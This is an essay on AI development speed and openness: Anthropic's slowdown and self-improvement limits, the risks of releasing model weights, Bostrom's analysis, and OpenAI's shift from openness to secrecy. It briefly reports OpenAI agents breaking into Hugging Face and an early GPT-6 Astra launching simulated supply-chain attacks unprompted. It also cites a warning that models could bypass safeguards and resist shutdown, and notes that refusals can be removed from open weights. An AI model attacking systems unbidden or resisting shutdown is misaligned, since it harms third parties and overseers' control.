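Some of this spending takes customers and chips from other developers rather than speeding up the field. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion for capacity from SpaceXAI, the developer of the Grok models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. SpaceXAI cannot use that capacity for its own training while Anthropic rents it, but the payments help it build more. Nobody has measured how many months Anthropic's existence has brought powerful AI forward, so the example's figure of three months could be far too high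 or too low.

Anthropic's use of AI in its own research is a more recent source of acceleration, and METR considers it the main reason for the company's faster progress. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment, saying the details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. If he is right, secrecy limits how much Anthropic speeds up its rivals. But secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how much Anthropic is accelerating its own work.

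Critics point to Anthropic's business plan. On thezvi's reading of the October prospectus, the company intends to use AI to improve AI, expects to lose to its rivals if it fails, and would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Wharton School professor David Hsu said that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

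The new policy was first seriously tested in November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for a doubling of the pace of progress. The policy didn't require Anthropic to stop. Zinner explains that the company's plans for this stage include recording all critical AI development and using AI to look for security threats from human and AI insiders. Anthropic recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but says it cannot commit to following them alone. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, condemned Anthropic's "reckless race to recursive self-improvement", according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

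On 30 November, however, Amodei announced that Anthropic was slowing down on its own. It had postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work had not advanced far enough. The company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security, and has found and repaired over 18,000 flaws in its internal systems. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports Amodei's argument that six weeks is substantial when only a few months separate the leading American companies.

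In the example, if each month of delay removes 0.42 points of risk, delaying the whole frontier by six weeks (about 1.4 months) would remove 0.58 points. The pause would still be worthwhile if it also lowered Anthropic's chance of being first from 25% to 20%, which would lose 0.25 points of displacement. But Anthropic can delay the whole frontier only while it is ahead. If a rival kept the frontier moving at its old speed, the pause would bring only the loss of 0.25 points.

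Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new advanced model to help build the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, and Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the difference to competition and pressure from investors. The length matters because Anthropic now trains models in quick succession. The Indian Express lists three internal models whose training finished in July, in August or September, and in September or October. A wait of 60 to 90 days could exceed the gap between two such models, so a new model might never help to build its immediate successor, whereas a 14-day wait only delays that help.

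### Whether other companies follow

Other leading developers published safety frameworks after the first Responsible Scaling Policy, as one would expect from a Race to the Top, but they may also have done so because governments and researchers were asking for them. The same influence could also lower standards. GovAI worries that companies will use version 3.0 of the policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and says that whether the change does good overall depends partly on how they react.

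Amodei's "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on 12 September 2026, offers a clearer test because it contains specific proposals. He proposed that each frontier company give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments seek similar agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

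Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied the same day that he agreed with the need for pacing and that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Google DeepMind also supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed it.

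OpenAI's promise to accept evaluators is the best evidence of influence, since a direct rival adopted a specific and inconvenient measure within hours. Amodei also points to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he says advocates similar steps across the industry. thezvi calls the original commitment excellent but says the companies have not given evaluators the same access as employees, partly to protect trade secrets. OpenAI might also have accepted evaluators without Anthropic's example, since it had just suffered an alarming incident of its own and Altman said its staff had been discussing pacing for weeks.

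Only a law could make reluctant companies follow a safety-focused developer's lead, and Anthropic's critics and defenders cite different actions on legislation, too. Calvin objects to a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in his view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. thezvi thought the draft was not clearly better than no law.

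Amodei took a stronger position in November. He called for mandatory risk assessments, independent tests, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and measures to control the pace of the frontier. Under this plan, regulators could block the training or release of models they consider unacceptably risky, states could pass stricter rules in most areas, and companies would remain liable for harm they cause by carelessness. Such a law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so Anthropic could slow down without giving up its place at the frontier.

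## Releasing model weights

A company that offers its model through a website or an API (a connection for other programs) keeps the model on its own computers, so it can watch for misuse, ban users, repair a safeguard that has failed and withdraw the model. When it publishes the weights, it gives up these powers permanently, because it cannot take back the copies other people have downloaded.

A published model still has the behaviors it learned in training, such as refusing harmful requests, but people who hold the weights can remove those too. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested a leading Chinese open model and found it moderately robust against publicly known tricks for getting around refusals. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) warns that users who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards, no matter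 how well those resist such tricks.

### What a release does in each world

Publishing weights makes research and competition easier. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses open models for some of its safety research because that work requires access to the weights. Publishing weights also saves businesses money. The European bank Revolut says its coding costs fell by 90% after it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*. Such savings may be most of what AI has to offer in a bounded world. They would continue in an unbounded world but matter little compared with the danger of a catastrophe.

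Open weights also give users privacy and independence. A hospital can keep patient records on its own machines, and no supplier can change or withdraw the model it relies on. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, told Cybernews that Hugging Face had no access to sufficiently capable frontier models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic named Papadatos calls this overstated because a criminal gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

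Of the considerations in releasing model weights, the risk of misuse changes most with the limits of machine capability. Criminals with open models can steal money and shut down hospitals even if capability is bounded, but if it is unbounded, a single malicious user with enough chips may be an unacceptable risk.

Publishing weights also helps rivals. In a bounded world, a country may welcome this, because it gains influence when others build on its technology. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that open releases put Chinese technology into workflows around the world, and that Beijing could have stopped them but didn't. In an unbounded world, the same releases could give away a decisive lead.

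Releasing model weights also affects the concentration of power. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that open models help prevent a top-down system in which a government could interfere with people's access to information. If machine capability is bounded, open models also protect customers from high prices. If it is unbounded, much more is at stake, because a company or government that alone controls superintelligence might rule permanently.

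A higher limit on machine capability makes both misuse and monopoly more dangerous. Suppose that capability has no limit and that, with closed weights, there is a 20% chance that a small group takes permanent power and a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misuse or loss of control. If publishing the weights lowers the first risk to 12% and raises the second to 15%, the combined risk falls from 30% to 27%. If publication raises the second risk to 20% instead, the combined risk rises to 32%. The choice also depends on values. Someone who considers permanent rule by a small group half as bad as a catastrophe would narrowly oppose publication even in the first case, because the weighted risk would rise from 20 (10 + 10) to 21 (6 + 15).

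Open weights can check a monopoly only if they are close to the frontier and people have the chips to run them. An open model that is a year behind may be useless against a company with superintelligence, but it can still help someone make a weapon, because the risk of misuse depends on how capable the model is rather than how close it is to the frontier. Preventing a monopoly is therefore a much stronger reason to release a leading developer's best model than to release a weaker one.

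### Bostrom's analysis of openness

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examined these questions before today's language models existed. Bostrom uses "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as practicable.

Bostrom considers nearly every kind of openness desirable in the short term. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so free access lets more people benefit. Over a longer period, forcing companies to share everything could reduce research, because they would profit less from their discoveries. But a single developer that chooses to be more open probably speeds up progress, and he expects faster progress in ordinary AI to do more good than harm.

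He considers two problems with advanced AI. The *control problem* is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The *political problem* is how to ensure that the people who control these systems use them for the common good.

Openness makes the control problem harder by bringing competitors closer together. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in computing power and data. Bostrom imagines a safety method that needs six months of work after the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a four-month lead that did this work would be overtaken two months before finishing it. A close race also discourages safety measures that weaken performance, such as one that makes an AI run a hundred times slower. With enough competitors near the frontier, at least one will probably go ahead without adequate safeguards.

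The effects on the political problem are more mixed. Closer competition makes it less likely that one developer will monopolize the benefits. Bostrom quotes Elon Musk's 2015 argument that the best defence against misuse is to give AI to as many people as possible. But openness could help a small group take control if advanced AI needs only one more algorithmic idea. Without openness, the group would have to make every earlier discovery itself, which favours large organizations.

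A world with many independent powers may also be unable to protect itself. Suppose biotechnology makes it cheap to engineer a destructive microbe but extremely expensive to defend against one. Somebody will probably release such a microbe eventually, and each additional group with the technology makes this more likely. Bostrom thinks the world might be safer as a *singleton*, in which a single agency makes decisions at the highest level. A singleton doesn't have to be a dictatorship, since many people could share in its decisions.

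He also doesn't expect AI systems to keep each other under control just because there are many of them. If developers build them from the same code, they may all have the same flaw. He points out that competition among modern humans did little to protect the other human species that once shared the planet with us.

The best argument for openness about advanced AI is that outsiders can help to make it safe. Developers can deceive themselves about safety more easily than about capability, because they get clearer feedback on capability. Outsiders may correct that bias, and they may also be more willing to work on safety, which benefits everyone, than on making someone else's product stronger. Bostrom reaches a different verdict on each kind of information:

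| What the developer shares | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Source code and science | Good in the near term, but can make the race dangerously close as advanced AI approaches |
| Safety methods and risk analysis | Good, as long as they do not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed, because they help society prepare but may intensify the race |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good, because they build trust |

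From the viewpoint of reducing existential risk, he tentatively judges that closer competition makes both problems worse. People who care mainly about those alive today may see it differently. They have more reason to want the benefits of superintelligence early, because almost 1% of the population dies each year.

Model weights do not fit neatly into any row of the table. Releasing them gives others the result of an expensive training run, and so the benefit of the computing power spent on it, but not necessarily the method. A release therefore narrows the gap in what people can use more than the gap in what they can build next. It threatens a leader's safety margin somewhat less than openness about algorithms does, but it is more useful to someone who only wants to misuse the finished system.

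Bostrom thinks that if advanced AI is far away, a developer might publish now and stop later, since early discoveries would have spread by then anyway. But a developer that can stop at any time cannot credibly promise to share the most powerful systems. If machine capability is bounded, the dangerous stage would never come, so the developer would never have to stop.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposes judging a release by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds beyond that of existing tools. If a search engine already gives a criminal the same help, publishing the model adds little risk. The comparison should also include closed models, whose safeguards may be weak, and open models already available.

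Whether it is better to release a model's weights can change as models improve. Suppose the possible harm from a model equals the square of its capability. If the best open model is at 10, releasing one at 9 adds no harm, because criminals already have something better. Releasing one at 11 adds 121 − 100 = 21. Once the best open model is at 20, releasing one at 21 adds 441 − 400 = 41, although the improvement is the same size.

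Small increases in harm can also add up to a large one. Ten releases that each raise capability by one point, from 10 to 20, add between 21 and 39 units of harm each, or 300 in total. A government willing to accept 40 units per release would approve all ten, even if it would have rejected a single model that went from 10 to 20 at once. It can avoid this by also setting a limit that stays the same when somebody publishes a new model.

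If machine capability is bounded, updating the baseline for comparison is often reasonable because defenders adapt to each new level. But if a release takes capability beyond what organized opposition can counter, defenders may be unable to improve afterwards. Comparing the model with existing tools then gives the right warning only if someone does it before publication and can predict what users will do with the weights. Marginal risk covers only the harm, so a decision must also consider how the release would affect research, privacy and the balance of power.

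### How far open models are behind

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its general capability index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models more than eight months apart, so the gap looks larger in points than in months.

The Chinese company Moonshot, for example, released Kimi K2.6 in April with a score of 151.6. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap, so a single pair of models is weak evidence of the exact lag.

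Results for cyberattacks vary more. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks but was up to seven months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent estimate for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

| Source and date of estimate | What it measures | Lag |
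|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months |
| AISI, tests of models from January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

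These estimates do not show a steady trend, partly because the organizations use different tests. The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, suggests that public benchmarks understate it by almost a factor of two, although private tests may exaggerate it when outside providers run the open models badly. AISI's estimate may also be too high, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models it tested.

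The average lag also does not predict how soon open developers will match a sudden advance. AISI observed some of its largest jumps in cyber capability with the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and warned that its lag estimate might not hold for them. In CAISI's tests of how well models turn software flaws into attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21 out of 100, GPT-5.5 scored 41 and Mythos Preview scored 57.

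Attackers benefit from low prices as well as capability. A long simulated attack cost AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. AISI estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did not get as far. Defenders can use the same cheap models to look for flaws in their own systems.

### Four months to prepare

If a closed model crosses a dangerous threshold, the lag before people can download a similar model gives defenders time to prepare. A four-month lag gives them about 17 weeks. Suppose it takes four weeks to test the closed model and give defenders access, and they then repair 5% of the remaining serious flaws each week. After 13 weeks of repairs, 0.95¹³, or 51%, of the flaws remain. A seven-month lag allows about 26 weeks of repairs, after which 26% remain.

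In its comparison, AISI measures the lag from the closed model's release date. A developer can give defenders more time by giving them access before that date. It can also use the model to help fix flaws, which may matter more than an extra month if AI finds flaws faster than people can fix them.

Publishing a security fix also creates a risk, because an attacker can study it to find the flaw and attack users who have not yet received the update. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox web browser into working attacks on six releases before the fixes reached users, for roughly $1,000 each. For those flaws, the relevant deadline was the next browser update rather than the arrival of a stronger open model.

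Fewer such repairs are possible against biological threats, because no software update can remove a weakness in the human body. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models it tested, though less often than other Chinese models. Four months might be enough to improve how laboratories screen for dangerous orders, but it is hardly enough to develop and distribute a new vaccine.

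If the threshold is the power to overcome organized human opposition, repairing individual flaws won't be enough. Governments would have to strengthen their defences as a whole or prevent every comparable release within the lag, and one developer who disagreed could defeat the second approach by releasing a model.

### Releases and rules in 2026

Chinese companies lead in open weights. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, was probably the most capable open model when it appeared in June. Other important Chinese releases include Moonshot's Kimi K3, DeepSeek's V4 series and Alibaba's Qwen models. American companies have also published weights, including those of Google DeepMind's Gemma 4, which comes with restrictions on its use, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Europe's best-known open developer is the French company Mistral AI. According to Cybernews, Mistral signed an open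 letter in July, along with Microsoft and Palantir, as major companies called for more open-weight models.

Until recently, Chinese regulation mainly concerned online services within China, according to the Bulgarian news site Actualno. In September 2026, a Chinese standards committee warned for the first time, in a new version of its AI safety framework, that the strongest models could bypass their safeguards and resist being shut down. Alibaba and Tencent have released advanced models with reduced ability to carry out cyberattacks. But only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies came with published safety results, according to an October analysis that Actualno cites.

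DeepSeek went further on 3 December, when it set conditions for publishing weights. Its policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company compares each new model with existing ones separately in each area, so a model with a modest overall ranking can still face restrictions, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains. There are three levels:

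- If a model is weaker than the best open model, DeepSeek can publish it after the usual checks.
- If it equals or exceeds the best open model but not the closed frontier, it needs further analysis, protective measures and internal approval.
- If it reaches the closed frontier, DeepSeek cannot publish the weights without documented evidence that it is safely below the company's red lines.

DeepSeek tests models without the filters of its online service, since people who download the weights won't have those filters. It may release a model at the middle level in stages. At the highest level, it can delay the release, offer a different version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. It may also offer the model online without releasing the weights. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) notes that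 the company has not withheld any particular model so far.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training, invite outside experts to examine the model, or give selected researchers access before the public. AISI thinks a combination of such measures could reduce the risk, but says no current approach guarantees safety.

In the United States, the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of certain closed frontier models. It reportedly doesn't yet cover open models (The Next Web). Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, but only at the right chokepoints. Chip supply is an obvious candidate, because the largest models are of little use to someone without the hardware to run them.

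DeepSeek's levels resemble a test of marginal risk, and they share its weakness when capability keeps rising. If closed models improve much faster than open ones, a model that would once have reached the highest level falls to a lower one, though it is just as dangerous. If AI levels off, open models catch up with the closed frontier and reach the highest level even if they are fairly harmless. The comparison is therefore strictest when capability is bounded and most lenient when it is unbounded, which is when a mistake would do the most harm. Only the red lines can correct this, because they do not depend on how good other companies' models are. DeepSeek says it bases them mainly on expert judgement and an international discussion that is still at an early stage.

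## OpenAI's move from openness to secrecy

Bostrom thought that a developer might publish its early work and stop as advanced AI came closer. OpenAI has done roughly that. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit that encouraged its staff to publish, and it now sells access to its best models without revealing how it built them. If its leaders chose secrecy because they expected AI to become dangerously powerful, they treated publication as a choice whose value reverses as AI becomes more capable. But OpenAI also needed money and had rivals and critics to respond to.

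### The founding promise and Alexander's objection

When OpenAI (2015) announced its founding on 11 December 2015, it said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world. Donors had committed $1 billion, so the laboratory did not have to earn a return. Sam Altman, who co-chaired it with Elon Musk, went further, telling the journalist Steven Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil". Altman answered that many AI systems would stop the occasional bad actor, much as most people work together to contain the dangerous few. He was more afraid of a single AI that nothing could counteract.

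Six days after the announcement, the blogger Scott Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) that malicious users were the wrong thing to worry about. He describes a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because he skips the tests. Alexander hopes the best researchers will join Dr. Good and give her a head start.

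Suppose Dr. Good needs two years to discover how to build a superintelligence and one more year to test it, while Dr. Amoral would need four years to make the same discoveries. If Dr. Good keeps her work secret, she finishes a year before him. If she publishes as she goes, he can switch on his machine after two years, when she has only begun testing.

The argument assumes a *hard takeoff*, in which AI improves very quickly, and that powerful AI is difficult to control. Alexander grants that if AI improves slowly and is easy to control, openness has a benefit, because it keeps anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. In his account, then, whether publication is good or harmful depends on speed and control as well as on the limit of machine capability. People could recover from Dr. Amoral's mistake if capability were bounded, and publication might still be good without that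 bound if progress were slow and control reliable.

Alexander also doubts that the benefit is large. Microsoft once seemed to have an unbreakable monopoly with Windows, but Apple and Google outcompeted it, and a government can break up a company that becomes too powerful. A monopoly on AI is truly frightening only if the AI improves so quickly that its owner could defeat the army before the government reacted, and nobody should publish AI like that.

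This answer is weaker if the government itself owns the monopoly. Alexander points out that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage when it alone had nuclear weapons, but that is a single case.

### Sutskever's email

On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, sent Musk a link to the essay. He warned that publishing AI would not solve the safety problem and might be very dangerous. Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues at OpenAI, and Ilya Sutskever, its research director, replied the same day.

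Sutskever summarized the argument that if there is a hard takeoff, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything helps an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build an unsafe one. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it came closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk answered "Yup", copying Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief technology officer.

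*Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), from the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the exchange from the court record of Musk's lawsuit against Altman. OpenAI (2024) had already quoted the email in a public reply to Musk. The quotation in the reply's main text ends just before a parenthetical remark in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy for recruitment in the short and possibly the medium term.

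OpenAI's leaders already had a safety reason for secrecy when OpenAI was three weeks old and had no product to protect. But the remark about recruitment shows that openness was partly a way to attract researchers, so OpenAI could have become less open simply because it no longer needed openness to hire people.

Each of the three possible explanations leads us to expect a different pattern:

| Explanation | What OpenAI should hold back | When it should become more open again |
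|---|---|---|
| Rising expected capability | Whatever would most help a careless or malicious developer | When a model turns out weaker than it feared |
| Commercial interest | Whatever it can sell or a rival could copy | When giving a model away attracts customers |
| Outside pressure | Whatever critics, rivals or officials make it costly to release | When they start to demand openness |

### The Charter and GPT-2

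OpenAI made Sutskever's expectation public in 2018. It said in its Charter, a statement of principles, that it published most of its research but expected to publish less in future because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important. This fits the first explanation well, particularly because OpenAI did not launch a commercial product until 2020.

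However, by its own account, OpenAI had realized in early 2017 that building AGI would take billions of dollars a year, and its founders were discussing a for-profit company by the end of that year. The Charter says that OpenAI expects to need substantial resources. The safety clause was also convenient for a laboratory that would soon be looking for investors, though nothing suggests that it was a pretext.

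The first test came in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it for fake news, impersonation and spam, and instead released a version less than a tenth of the size. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quotes the Charter's clause and calls the decision an experiment. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, to watch for harm at each stage.

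Partners studied the models in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's texts. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the next largest scored 6.72. This small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda.

OpenAI also built a detector that recognized about 95% of the full model's texts, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. For example, if the detector also wrongly flagged 5% of human texts, and 100 of 10,000 texts came from the model, it would flag 95 of those texts and 495 human ones. More than four out of five flagged texts would then be human.

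Soon after OpenAI first announced GPT-2, the digital rights group EFF objected that hinting at dangers without backing them up carried its own risks. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some researchers told MIT Technology Review that these replications made the secrecy pointless. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

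The first explanation fits both the delay and the eventual release, since the model turned out less harmful than OpenAI had feared. But OpenAI feared fake text, an ordinary harm that can occur even if machine capability is limited, rather than a takeoff. Commercial interest explains less, because OpenAI still gave the full model away after setting up its for-profit company in March 2019, a month after it announced GPT-2. The replications may have mattered more, because withholding a model achieves little once other groups have built the same thing.

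*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) calls the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" in retrospect, but credits it with teaching OpenAI to release its systems step by step. The feared harm did not appear, but OpenAI couldn't have known that in February 2019, and waiting nine months to find out had fairly minor drawbacks.

### GPT-3 and GPT-4

OpenAI didn't publish the weights of GPT-3. From June 2020, customers could only use the model through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons:

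- Selling access helped to pay for its research, safety and policy work.
- The models were so large that few others could afford to run them, so a service would be more useful to small businesses.
- OpenAI could respond to misuse by cutting off a customer.

The second reason supports offering a service but not withholding the weights, because OpenAI could have offered the service and released the weights too. The third was a real advantage. In its comment to a US government agency on open weights, OpenAI (2024) says it worked with Microsoft to stop state-backed hackers from using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

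Still, GPT-3 was the first step toward secrecy that commercial interest explains better than expected capability does. Sutskever's email was about sharing the science, because a careless developer could use it to build something more powerful. With GPT-3, OpenAI published a scientific paper but withheld the weights. This makes sense for a company that wants to sell a model or prevent its misuse, but it does little to stop such a developer from using the published science.

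In September, Microsoft (2020) announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI's for-profit company, and its investment exceeded $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School. Fear of misuse can explain why OpenAI wanted few copies of the model in circulation, but not why it sold special rights to an investor.

With GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI kept the science secret too. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not disclose the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons, and said it planned to share more details with outsiders who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of transparency.

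According to Fortune (2023), Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been "flat out" wrong to share so much if AGI was going to be extremely powerful. The admission is odd because he had written in 2016 that the openness should be temporary.

A month later, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said that openness prevents AI's builders from concentrating power in their own hands, but that publishing the powerful models of the future would be irresponsible. He added that current capability was not that high, although OpenAI was already closed. By his account, then, the danger of existing models did not fully explain why OpenAI was closed.

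OpenAI's 2024 comment supports this reading. The company wrote that it did not rate even its most capable models as especially risky, and that the difference in safeguards between open and closed models had limited consequences for now. It had also found that GPT-4 did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological threat.

A defender of the first explanation can reply that OpenAI had to hide GPT-4's training method because others could use it to build more dangerous successors. Sutskever made this argument in his email, and it makes sense even if GPT-4 was harmless. But rivals wanted the same details for commercial reasons, so we can't infer from the secrecy about GPT-4 which motive was stronger. The argument also justifies hiding the method more than hiding the weights.

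Meanwhile, OpenAI published the weights of some smaller products, such as CLIP, which matches images with text, and Whisper, which transcribes speech. This is consistent with both explanations, since these models were neither very dangerous nor OpenAI's main source of income.

### Why OpenAI published weights again in 2025

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first language model with open weights since GPT-2, in two sizes. Rising expected capability does not easily explain this release. The models were far more capable than GPT-2, and powerful AI was six years closer, so following the advice in Sutskever's email would have made OpenAI more secretive.

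The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to competition. In January, Altman admitted that DeepSeek had reduced OpenAI's lead and said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. In April, when OpenAI announced its plan for an open model, Naveen Rao of the software company Databricks told Fortune (2025) that value was moving from the models to the applications that companies build on them, and that an open model would let OpenAI reach customers who did not want to use ChatGPT or its API.

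Altman's explanation at the release was that OpenAI wanted to put AI in the hands of as many people as possible and enable new kinds of research (Fortune, 2025). He had made almost the same argument in 2015, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI waited until 2025 to act on it again.

The first explanation can still hold in a modified form. In its 2024 comment, OpenAI proposed testing each powerful model for catastrophic risks before release, including what malicious users could do by modifying an open model. Under this rule, a company can expect superintelligence soon and still publish a model that passes the tests. DeepSeek's releases had also lowered the added risk of releasing another open model.

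But the modified explanation doesn't account for the timing either. OpenAI considered GPT-4 fairly safe in March 2024 and kept its weights private. The main change over the following year was in the competition. OpenAI had also begun to take rivals into account in its safety rules, and its April 2025 framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, responded that its safety commitments were not "carved in stone", according to Fortune (2025).

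With gpt-oss, OpenAI shared a product of its research but kept the methods behind its best models to itself. This did not restore the openness of 2015, but it is close to what Sutskever had said "Open" should mean.

### Astra's restricted release

GPT-6 Astra is the best evidence for the first explanation. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI said it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its safety framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities. Two days later, OpenAI began to release a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. The company plans to expand access and loosen the restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

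AISI's tests suggest that the danger was real. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of Astra carried out a supply-chain attack (an attack through software the victim trusts) in 29.2% of simulated runs without being asked to. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

OpenAI restricted the ability that its tests had identified as dangerous and sold the rest of the model. This meant giving up some sales, at least for a time. We would not expect that from commercial interest alone, although avoiding responsibility for a major cyberattack also protects a company's business. OpenAI was also under outside pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July.

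Altman had, however, mentioned the possibility of such restrictions in April, before that attack, when he wrote in *Our principles* that OpenAI might at times have to give users less freedom to make society more resilient. The Decoder points out that he reserves the right to change course, and reads the principles as a likely response to criticism of OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. The principle is flexible enough that it would also have fitted the opposite decision, so it is weak evidence of a plan.

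OpenAI's rules give safety some formal protection from commercial interests. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the company's restructuring, the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can in effect halt a model's release, and directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests in such decisions. It is not publicly known whether these rules determined how OpenAI released Astra.

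The restrictions also go beyond what Sutskever proposed in 2016. He wanted to stop sharing the science but let everyone benefit from the finished AI. With Astra, OpenAI withheld part of the finished AI as well.

### The Musk lawsuit

Musk left OpenAI in 2018 and sued it in 2024, complaining that it had become a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft (Fortune, 2024). OpenAI responded by publishing an email in which Musk had replied "Yup" to its plan to become less open. The email does not mention a for-profit company or an exclusive licence.

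Other documents show that competition mattered from the beginning. In a May 2015 email included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman told Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. In its timeline of the dispute, OpenAI says that Musk demanded majority ownership and absolute control of a for-profit version in 2017, and told the company in December 2018 to raise billions a year or "forget it". OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit, so its choice of what to publish in the timeline probably favours its side.

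The record also connects two of the explanations. OpenAI says it needed billions because it expected AGI to require enormous computing power. As a nonprofit it had raised roughly $135 million, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others. One year at $1 billion would have cost about seven times that total. If its leaders had expected AI to level off early, they would have had less reason to seek so much money, and therefore less need to protect a product.

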